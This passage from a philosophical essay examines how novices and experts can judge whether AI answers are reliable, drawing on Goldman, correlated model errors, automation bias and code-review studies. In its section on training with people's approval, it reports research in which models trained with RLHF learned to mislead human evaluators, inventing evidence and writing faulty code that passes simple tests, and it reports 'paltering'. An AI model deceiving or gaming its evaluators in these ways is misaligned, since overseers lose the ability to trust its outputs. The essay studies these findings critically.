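A novice cannot check many of the claims in an expert's argument, so he can seldom see for himself that it is sound. He may still learn something from watching her debate another expert. If she rebuts every point her rival makes, and the rival never rebuts hers, a plausible explanation is that she knows more. Goldman calls this pattern "dialectical superiority". He puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without being better informed.

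Language models produce quick, fluent replies on almost any subject. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive such replies are, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

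The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. The systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When 43 of the debaters came back for coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, they did not become significantly more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

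The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. An AI that had to write at human length and speed only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up. At follow-up, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

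These experiments weaken the inference from a persuasive performance to knowledge, though they don't test dialectical superiority directly, because nobody argued the other side. The AI argued for stances that the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well, so its success isn't evidence that it had worked out which stances were right. The inference has some basis with people, who usually have to study a subject before they can talk about it fluently and at length, but a model can produce dozens of claims about a subject even when it is unreliable on that subject.

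A novice could ask a specialist, or a second model, to look for errors in a model's proof. An objection that the first model can't answer counts against it, and a real error makes the proof wrong however well it is written. But the second model's failure to find an error is only weak evidence that the proof is correct if both models tend to miss the same things.

### Agreement among experts

A claim does not always become more credible when another expert accepts it. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more by polling them.

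Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when they are independent than when one copies the other. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and both say yes. If they are independent, both will say yes in 64% of the cases where yes is correct (0.8 × 0.8) and in 4% of the cases where it isn't (0.2 × 0.2). The odds are then 16 to 1 in favour of yes, a probability of about 94%. If the second source copies the first, the two figures are 80% and 20%, and the probability stays at 80%.

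| How the second source answers | Both say yes when yes is correct | Both say yes when no is correct | Probability that yes is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise independently | 72% | 12% | 86% |
| Always copies | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Goldman proves a more general result. Let X and Y be two sources and H the claim on which they agree. Y's agreement adds support only if Y is more likely to share X's belief in H when H is true than when H is false:

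P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If a follower is just as likely to agree with a guru when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right, his agreement adds no evidence for the guru's claim, even if he agrees only 40% of the time.

David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that choosing whom to follow can take judgement. If well-informed patients tend to leave bad doctors, a doctor's long list of patients is evidence of her skill, even if none of them questions a diagnosis. The calculation above avoids this difficulty by fixing the first source's reliability in advance. A novice rarely knows how reliable a source is, so he may learn something about it from the number of followers.

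A novice should give extra weight to a second opinion only if they have some reason to think that the person giving it could have caught the first expert's mistake. Two laboratories that ran separate experiments meet this condition. So does a scientist who heard a colleague's reasons and looked hard for flaws before agreeing.

Models from different companies often make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models, most of them to multiple-choice questions. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate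 two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they had different developers and designs.

These figures describe what happens when both models are wrong, but they don't measure how often the models are wrong together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) addresses that question for forecasting by comparing predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It calls the three models, in effect, "a single oracle with noise". The average correlation between their errors is 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

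GPT-4o is an old model by now, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found much the same problem. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but voting didn't reveal which one. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes.

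A novice gains little from a second source that is usually wrong when the first is. Why the sources share errors matters less to him. Shared errors don't prove that models copy one another, since exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, and clever people fall for the same ones. Comparing models can still reveal an error, because two that contradict each other can't both be right. If they agree, he would learn more from a source that works differently, such as an experiment or a specialist's own calculation, than from a third model.

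### Appraisal by other experts

A novice can also ask what other experts think of an expert. Degrees, professional licences and work experience all reflect their opinions, and he can use them without understanding her subject. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement among experts. Examiners pass a student when she has mastered the methods they consider basic and accepts what they take to be the basic facts, so if the whole field is mistaken about something, the novice can't tell from her qualification.

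Test scores are the closest thing a model has to a degree, but they may be weaker evidence of overall ability. An examiner who has heard a student explain ten proofs can guess how well she will explain an eleventh, because he has seen in other students which abilities go together. A model may solve a hard problem and then fail one that any student who had solved the first would find easy. Its test score is still evidence, but mostly of how well it will answer similar questions.

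A source is harder to judge when it knows more than whoever is judging it. Kim and colleagues show this in a simple setting by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This method overrated models less accurate than the judge, because the key counted shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. A human referee who judged a model by whether it agreed with him would misjudge it in the same way.

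Referees do better if they can test a model's reasons or results instead. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies Hardwig's idea of dependence to AI systems and proposes that people base their trust on properties they can verify: demonstrated competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour. But someone must be able to verify these properties, and the paper warns that critical review by humans could become obsolete. A novice who relies on such appraisals therefore needs some assurance that the appraisers, whether institutions or other machines, were competent to make them.

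### Interests and biases

If only one of two experts has something to gain from her answer, a novice has reason to prefer the other. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. It would be foolish to ignore this gap, though it doesn't prove that money distorted anyone's judgement, since companies may sponsor studies mainly of their more promising drugs. Hardwig also allows a layman to refuse to defer to an expert who is lying or has a stake in the outcome. He thinks such objections matter more to laymen than to the expert's peers, who can test her arguments directly.

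A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to detect. Goldman suggests that researchers who compete for funding might habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. A novice who asked for a second opinion would then hear the same exaggeration.

Although a model has no salary or career to protect, its developer has a commercial interest in how the model is seen. OpenAI would gain if people believed its model had settled the Yang–Mills problem, so a reader may discount the company's announcement as he would a drug company's press release. He therefore has reason to want independent evidence, but knowing about the company's interest gives him little help in deciding whether the proof is correct, since a gap in a proof may have nothing to do with anyone's interests.

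Instructions are a more direct source of bias. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems to persuade, and a campaign or a shop could do the same without telling its chatbot's users. Developers could also decide which positions their models will argue for. Users therefore have reason to ask who set up a system and what they wanted from it. Even a system set up with good intentions may be unreliable, because some of the models in these experiments were much less accurate than others.

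### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can use this evidence even if they can't check the expert's answers at first, because claims only an expert can judge today may be easy for anyone to judge later. In 2000, hardly anyone but an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, people there will be able to check by looking up. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have found a fault can tell whether the engine starts after the repair.

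When there are many possible answers, repeated success of this kind is unlikely to be luck. A doctor who regularly picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands probably isn't guessing. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts have trained or recommend. Goldman concedes that novices often can't check these records. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses.

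This evidence transfers to AI models better than the others do, and in one way it is easier to collect. Testers can put ten thousand questions to a model in an afternoon, which they couldn't do with a surgeon. They can also run programs the model writes and wait to see whether its forecasts come true. But the record covers only that particular model, and developers replace their models often. A new version may have the same name and developer as the old one and still fail at something the old one did well, so people can't simply extend their trust to it as they might to a good surgeon's trainee.

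Goldman's method also works only if people can eventually see whether the source's answer was right, and they may never discover an error in pure mathematics. A source's record on shorter proofs that specialists have checked helps only if those proofs are similar enough to the 1,147-page one, which Van Cleve's argument also requires. Whether the proofs are similar enough is partly a statistical question.

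### An expert but not an ordinary informant

DuVall concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances, but not a credible "standard testifier", meaning a non-expert speaking under normal conditions. This looks paradoxical because one would expect experts to face the higher standard. On this view, a model might deserve trust about organic chemistry but not about whether the main road is closed.

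The case for expertise relies on Goldman's definition and on a fuller one from the philosopher Thomas Grundmann. He says an expert has more evidence about a subject than most people, reasons from it better than they do, and is competent as a result. An expert need not understand the subject. His example is the mathematician Ramanujan, who supposedly could see correct solutions without proofs. DuVall argues that a model can meet these conditions, but that users must check each model for each subject.

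Being an expert doesn't make a source credible, because a layperson may be unable to recognise its expertise. DuVall collects eleven marks that could help, including Goldman's five, and counts an expert as minimally credible if it has at least one of them. As an ordinary testifier, by contrast, the model fails on reductionist, non-reductionist and dualist accounts alike. (The introduction to the thesis is milder, and says that people can trust a model in this role if they do a lot of work themselves.)

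The two verdicts can be reconciled. People rely on defaults like Fricker's when they trust an ordinary informant, and those defaults don't extend to models. They believe an expert because they have evidence that she knows her subject. A chemist who has tested a model on hundreds of reactions has that kind of evidence about the model's knowledge of chemistry, but not about its knowledge of roadworks.

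But DuVall's standard for minimal credibility is too easy to meet. One of the eleven marks is skill at presenting a view and answering objections, and a model can have that skill on subjects where it is often wrong. DuVall applies the test only to models that really are experts, but a novice has only the marks to tell which those are. The novice should give most weight to marks that a model would be unlikely to have unless it usually got things right. The clearest example is a long record of correct answers to hard questions.

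## How well do people judge whether an AI answer is right?

Even a model that deserves trust on a subject is sometimes wrong, and its wrong answers usually look much like its right ones. In experiments, ordinary users tell the two apart only slightly better than chance. Experts do better when they have their own information to compare with the answer, but they also miss many errors that they had the training to catch.

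### What users think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely it was that a model's answer was correct. Each person saw 40 questions, each with the model's answer and an explanation of it. Some groups judged answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and others to trivia questions. The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. The study was published in Nature Machine Intelligence (UC Irvine, 2025).

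The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants did not see these probabilities.

Discrimination is measured by how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would produce this result half the time. Participants rated the right answer higher about 59% to 60% of the time, while the models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models' internal confidence scores therefore contained information about which answers were wrong that their explanations did not convey to readers.

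Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers picked them to cover a wide range of model confidence, which gave extra weight to questions that were hard for the models, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right. A user who knew its usual accuracy would have been too optimistic here. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the measure of that ability doesn't depend on how many answers are right.

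In a second set of experiments, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the certainty and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and the statement of certainty. People trusted the longer explanations more, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation beyond the statement of certainty.

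The wording about certainty had a large effect. When it matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't tell someone which answer is right, and most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

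The improvement still matters to someone who wants to avoid false beliefs, because she can decline to believe a doubtful answer without having a better one. But this works only if the model's wording reflects its accuracy, which she can't tell from the wording itself.

### Training on people's approval

Developers often train models on people's judgements, which could make errors harder to see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict such ratings, and adjust the first model so that its outputs score well. If raters overlook certain kinds of error, the training won't penalise them and may reward them.

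Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judge the answers of two small models. One model answered questions about long stories and gave an argument for each answer. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer to decide whether it was correct, and could consult the story. The other model wrote programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests.

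After RLHF, evaluators approved the models' outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers about the stories that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. For wrong programs, the share rose by 18.3 percentage points. The story model had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. The programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators look for.

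Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answers to some 86% to 88% of the questions. The second model, which supplied the scores, didn't see the stories at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true.

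Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the story experiment with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher scores by getting worse at the task. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned very little, but it didn't go back to earning higher scores by getting worse, so missing text may not be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on approval can give a model an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect usually is.

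Their criticism does not undermine one part of the 2024 result. People with the story in front of them and three minutes to use it accepted most of the wrong answers that came with a persuasive argument. An unusual kind of training produced those arguments, but that doesn't matter for this purpose.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that user satisfaction and misleading language can rise together after RLHF. More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating. In a test set about marketplace products, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading someone with true statements. The experiment did not measure whether readers would have caught these problems.

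### Physicians

Experts can check the content of an answer as well as its source, so they might be expected to do much better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

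| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the images in front of them, so they could check the machine's suggestions themselves. Yet when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced were wrong more often than right. Psychologists call this automation bias, a tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. A bare category produced it, without any fluent explanation. According to the review, the suggestions were simulated, so the figures don't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists in a clinic.

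*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulation, with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made a correct decision much more likely, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without help. It also cites evidence that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. This is a problem for outputs that people can barely check, where a reader most needs to be able to resist an error.

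Physicians also miss errors in text. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors AI-written drafts of replies to patients, some of which contained mistakes. According to a summary by epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty messages on average. Most of the doctors also said the drafts reduced their mental workload, which could be partly because they skipped the thinking that would have exposed the mistakes.

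Human checking sometimes works well. *For the record*, a review of tools that write clinical notes from speech, reports that checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was present can compare the note with what she remembers and may notice a wrong drug name. Omissions are harder to find because nothing on the page points to them.

A field trial also found evidence against doctors copying a chatbot wholesale in ordinary practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell which notes came from specialists who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient, and they did little better than chance. But the trial doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes the specialists would have caught, because the researchers didn't compare cases where its advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

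*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining a machine's advice to experts does not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation helps if the reader can test it against something. Otherwise it may only make the advice more persuasive, as longer explanations did for Steyvers and colleagues' participants.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

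People may get worse at checking a machine's work as the machine gets better. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, cites inspection research which found that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of the errors.

Laziness only partly explains why reviewers ignore warning signs in AI answers. When errors are rare, most warning signs are false alarms, just as most statements that seem dishonest are honest when few people lie. Suppose an unusual step appears in half of wrong answers and a tenth of right ones. An answer with such a step has about a 56% chance of being wrong if one in five answers is wrong, but only about a 5% chance if one in a hundred is. When errors are that rare, a sensible reviewer with many answers to read may stop investigating unusual steps.

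The errors that remain may also be harder to see, because developers tend to find and fix the obvious ones first. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programs had fewer common mistakes after training but were no more correct overall. A reviewer who has learned to spot typical errors may then have little idea what to look for.

Naito expresses the number of missed errors as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p the share that are wrong, and d the chance that a reviewer detects an error. Suppose that reviewers see 10,000 answers, 10% of them wrong, and catch 70% of the errors. They catch 700 and miss 300. If better models reduce the error rate to 1% and reviewers now catch only 40% of the errors, they catch 40 and miss 60. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

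So each reviewed answer is more likely to be right with the more accurate model, even though the rarity effect has made reviewers worse at catching errors. But if people respond to the improvement by asking ten times as many questions, reviewers will catch 400 errors and miss 600. That is fewer caught than with the old model, and twice as many missed. Anyone who judged the system by the number of errors caught would conclude that it had improved.

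Shortage of time makes this worse. Naito cites evidence that when promotion leaves patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. Academic referees are under similar pressure. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and the computer-security conference USENIX Security contained at least two references that a model had probably invented. Looking up a reference takes a minute and no expertise, so the referees surely could have caught these. Most of them probably never thought to check, since human authors seldom invent references.

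### Programmers whose output doubled

A software company provides the most detailed record of what happens to review when output grows. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can revert (undo) it.

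He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their co-workers in the same month and attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI use, though developers chose when to start using it.

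The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

If the 89% held in early 2025, these figures imply that about nine times as many pull requests now went without any human review. Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

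The stable rates are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the AI tools had begun to break the product every week, coworkers would have noticed and undone the changes. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat too, which is fair for a fall of six points, but the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%.

The merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence about whether people can judge AI-written code. A high merge rate could mean that the code was good or that reviewers had become lenient. People revert a change only after they notice a problem and decide that undoing the change is the best fix. If twice as many changes had hidden defects but people noticed half as large a share of them, the revert rate would stay the same. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Bug-fix pull requests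 per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general, but the records don't show whether the bugs were old or new.

Less human review may have done little harm, because the automated reviewers caught as much or the AI wrote sounder code. The company can't tell from the records, but it could find out by planting known errors in a sample of changes and counting how many its reviewers catch, or by having experts study a random sample of merged code without a time limit.

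Other studies have found mixed results on how closely people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI in open-source projects without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that the human review rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for others. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a minority of prolific contributors accounted for it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five AI agents received more comments than those from humans. These studies measure how much attention reviewers pay, not how many errors they find.

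### Replacing the cues

Listeners have some reason to trust a human speaker who talks fluently, sounds sure and gives plenty of detail, though these cues are poor guides to whether the speaker is lying. With machines, the same cues can mislead. Naito notes that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to process, and that models write fluently whether or not they are accurate. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, detail made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

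Being equally suspicious of all AI answers doesn't help people tell which ones are right. In experiments that Naito cites, people thought a text was less accurate if it was labelled as AI-generated, regardless of whether it was true or who had actually written it. A reader who trusts all such texts less by the same amount will believe fewer falsehoods, but also fewer truths.

There is probably no useful replacement for fluency as a cue to accuracy, and readers would do best to ignore it. Detail can still be useful if the reader checks some of it, for example by looking up a reference, repeating a calculation or running a program on an awkward input. She should choose the check herself and avoid the most obvious ones. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the trained model had learned to write faulty programs that passed such tests.

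Expressions of confidence are the easiest cue to fix, because people already respond sensibly to "I am not sure". A developer could make a model use these words only when its internal confidence is low, and testers could check whether answers marked "sure" are right more often than the rest. This is straightforward for multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key and for which confidence is a single number. It is harder for a long proof, which has thousands of steps and no answer key. A model's statement that it is 95% sure of such a proof means little until someone has measured how often comparable proofs given the same rating were correct.

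## Does a good record on answers people can check support the answers they cannot?

Nobody can measure how often unreadable proofs are correct, but a mathematician can find out how a model did on shorter proofs that specialists have read. If nearly all of those were correct, she may feel entitled to believe the 1,147-page proof too. She would be assessing the model without reading the proof, which is the main way to deny premise 2, the claim that nobody can assess the reliability of outputs beyond human review.

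Her reasoning has three steps:

1. On questions that people can check, the model is nearly always right.
2. The model is about as reliable on questions that people can't check.
3. So the model is probably right about this one.

Checking more answers supports the first step but not the second, and Goldman's advice about track records has the same gap.

### Ships and planets

In 1609 Galileo let Venetian officials look through his telescope at distant ships, and they could confirm what they had seen when the ships came into port. A few months later he found moons around Jupiter, which nobody could confirm this way. Philip Kitcher's *Real Realism* uses the telescope to explain what he calls the Galilean strategy, which extends ordinary ways of learning about everyday objects to things people can't observe. Roughly, a telescope that shows ships accurately should show planets accurately too, unless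 planets differ from ships in a way that affects how the telescope works. In *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, Magnus (2003) denies that the strategy supports an inference from success to truth, but agrees that it should lead people, by other routes, to believe in many things they can't observe.

If a telescope shows distant ships accurately, it is plausible to trust it on planets too, because glass bends light from both in the same way. This inference is less plausible for language models, because developers train them partly on questions with known answers and adjust them when they get those wrong. Developers can't do this with questions nobody can check, and if they train a model on human ratings instead, they may reward answers that only look right. Whether people can check an answer may therefore affect what a model has learned to do.

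### What a random sample can establish

Suppose a model writes 1,000 papers. Specialists could understand any of them but have time for only 60, so they check 60 at random and find them all correct. If a share p of a large collection is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen papers are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 60, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, and slightly less for a collection of only 1,000 papers. So if 5% or more of the papers were wrong, the specialists would very probably have found an error. Statisticians would say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the papers are wrong.

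That still allows nearly 50 wrong papers. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n correct draws in a row is about 3/n. The table gives more exact figures for a very large collection.

| Papers drawn at random, all correct | Highest share of wrong papers, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sampling therefore works well when the only problem is that there are too many outputs to check. Every paper had the same chance of being sampled, so the reader needs no separate argument that the 940 unread papers resemble the 60.

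Checking a sample doesn't work for papers that are too hard to read. Suppose nobody can follow 400 of the 1,000 papers, and the sample of 60 includes 24 of them. The specialists read the other 36 and find them all correct. They can conclude that at most about 8% of the 600 readable papers, or 48, are wrong. But they have learned nothing about the 400 unreadable papers, so up to 448 of the 1,000 could be wrong. If they replaced the 24 unreadable papers with readable ones, they would only learn more about the readable papers.

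Sampling also helps little with one very long proof, even if every step is easy to check. If someone checks 60 random steps out of 10,000 and finds no mistake, up to 5% of the steps could still be wrong, and one wrong step can invalidate the proof. If exactly one step is wrong, she must check 9,500 of the 10,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Small error rates also matter more in long proofs. Suppose each page has a 0.1% chance of containing a fatal error, independently of the others. A 10-page proof is then correct about 99% of the time, but a 1,147-page proof only about 32% of the time. The long proof would probably be wrong even if the model made no more errors per page than in its short ones. For the long proof to be 95% likely to be correct, the model could make a fatal error on only about one page in 22,000. Specialists would have to read about 67,000 randomly chosen pages without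 finding a fatal error to be confident that the rate was that low. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors aren't independent and a model may catch some of its own mistakes. Still, a nearly perfect record on short proofs may be weak evidence that a very long one is correct.

### Which record counts?

Without a random sample, people have to decide which past answers resemble the one they want to assess. Any answer belongs to many classes, and the model may have a different success rate in each. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Here is an invented record for a model that has just produced a 1,147-page proof in mathematical physics.

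| Class of proofs | Number scored | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| All the model's proofs | 5,000 | 98% |
| Proofs in mathematical physics | 400 | 93% |
| Proofs in mathematical physics over 50 pages | 12 | 75% |
| Proofs in mathematical physics over 1,000 pages | 0 | Unknown |

There is plenty of evidence about the widest class of proofs, but most of it concerns easier ones, and there is none about the narrowest class, which is the most relevant.

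A source's record can depend heavily on which cases are counted. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported in 2018 that a commercial program that guessed people's gender from photographs was right more than 99% of the time for lighter-skinned men but only about 65% of the time for darker-skinned women. Its average accuracy over everyone would have been a poor guide to its accuracy for either group.

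Reliabilists face a version of this difficulty called the generality problem, because they must say which type of process produced a belief before they can say how reliable it was. James Beebe proposed a statistical way to choose the type, which keeps narrowing the class by every factor that affects how often the process gets things right. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) argues that this approach either fails to give a definite answer or makes the problem trivial by counting a process as reliable whenever its answer is true. In the trivial case, nobody could use the reliability of a process to find out whether its answer was true.

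People don't always need a single reference class. If a model does equally well on algebra and geometry, and on long and short questions, it doesn't matter much which record they use. They can also look for trends, such as a steady fall in accuracy as proofs get longer. But a trend gets less dependable the further they extend it, and they may not know which trend to look for. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* argues that people and models can reach the same answers by very different processes. Two proofs that seem equally hard to a mathematician may therefore not be equally hard for the model.

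### Relying on a process nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys has argued that computational science often makes it impossible to examine how a model reaches its answers, which might otherwise be a way to avoid these difficulties. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all its epistemically relevant elements, and essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she couldn't know them all.

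In *Grounds for trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek take the relevant elements to be the steps that would justify the result. They distinguish having access to these steps from being able to survey them, which means checking them all in a limited time. For example, anyone could open the 17 million lines of code that Alpöge published for the Riemann Hypothesis, so everyone had access to the steps, but no person could survey them.

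If people could be justified only by surveying every step, they could hardly ever believe the result of a large computer simulation. Durán and Formanek's alternative is computational reliabilism. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, which is one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

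- **Verification and validation.** Researchers verify a simulation by checking that the program solves the intended equations correctly. They validate it by comparing its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. Ajelli and colleagues, for example, compared a simulation of an epidemic spreading among individual Italians with one based on people's movements between small areas. Agreement makes it less likely that a result comes from a quirk of one model, though it can't expose an error in the starting conditions that the two models shared.
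- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Programmers tend to keep methods that have worked and drop those that have failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source on its own.

Ordinary reliabilism requires only that the process be reliable. Durán and Formanek also require someone who calls a method of checking reliable to give reasons for saying so. They admit they can't say where the resulting chain of reasons ends.

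Their account treats the record as one source of evidence among several, which is an improvement on counting right answers. But the best source, verification, doesn't transfer easily to language models. An engineer can verify a weather simulation by comparing it with equations, whereas nobody can write equations that specify what a model should do when someone asks it for a new proof.

Durán (*Beyond transparency*, 2025) extends the view to machine learning and warns against relying on accuracy alone. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%,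 which suggests that it hadn't simply memorised the photographs.

Durán argues that this score still gives no reason to believe that a person is a criminal because of his face. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about them. He is right that the score isn't enough, but one can also explain this by the possibility that it doesn't carry over to other photographs. The network may have learned some difference between these two sets that doesn't exist elsewhere. In another well-known case, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. Its record would have held up only while wolves appeared in snow and huskies didn't.

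### Rare errors and unfamiliar conditions

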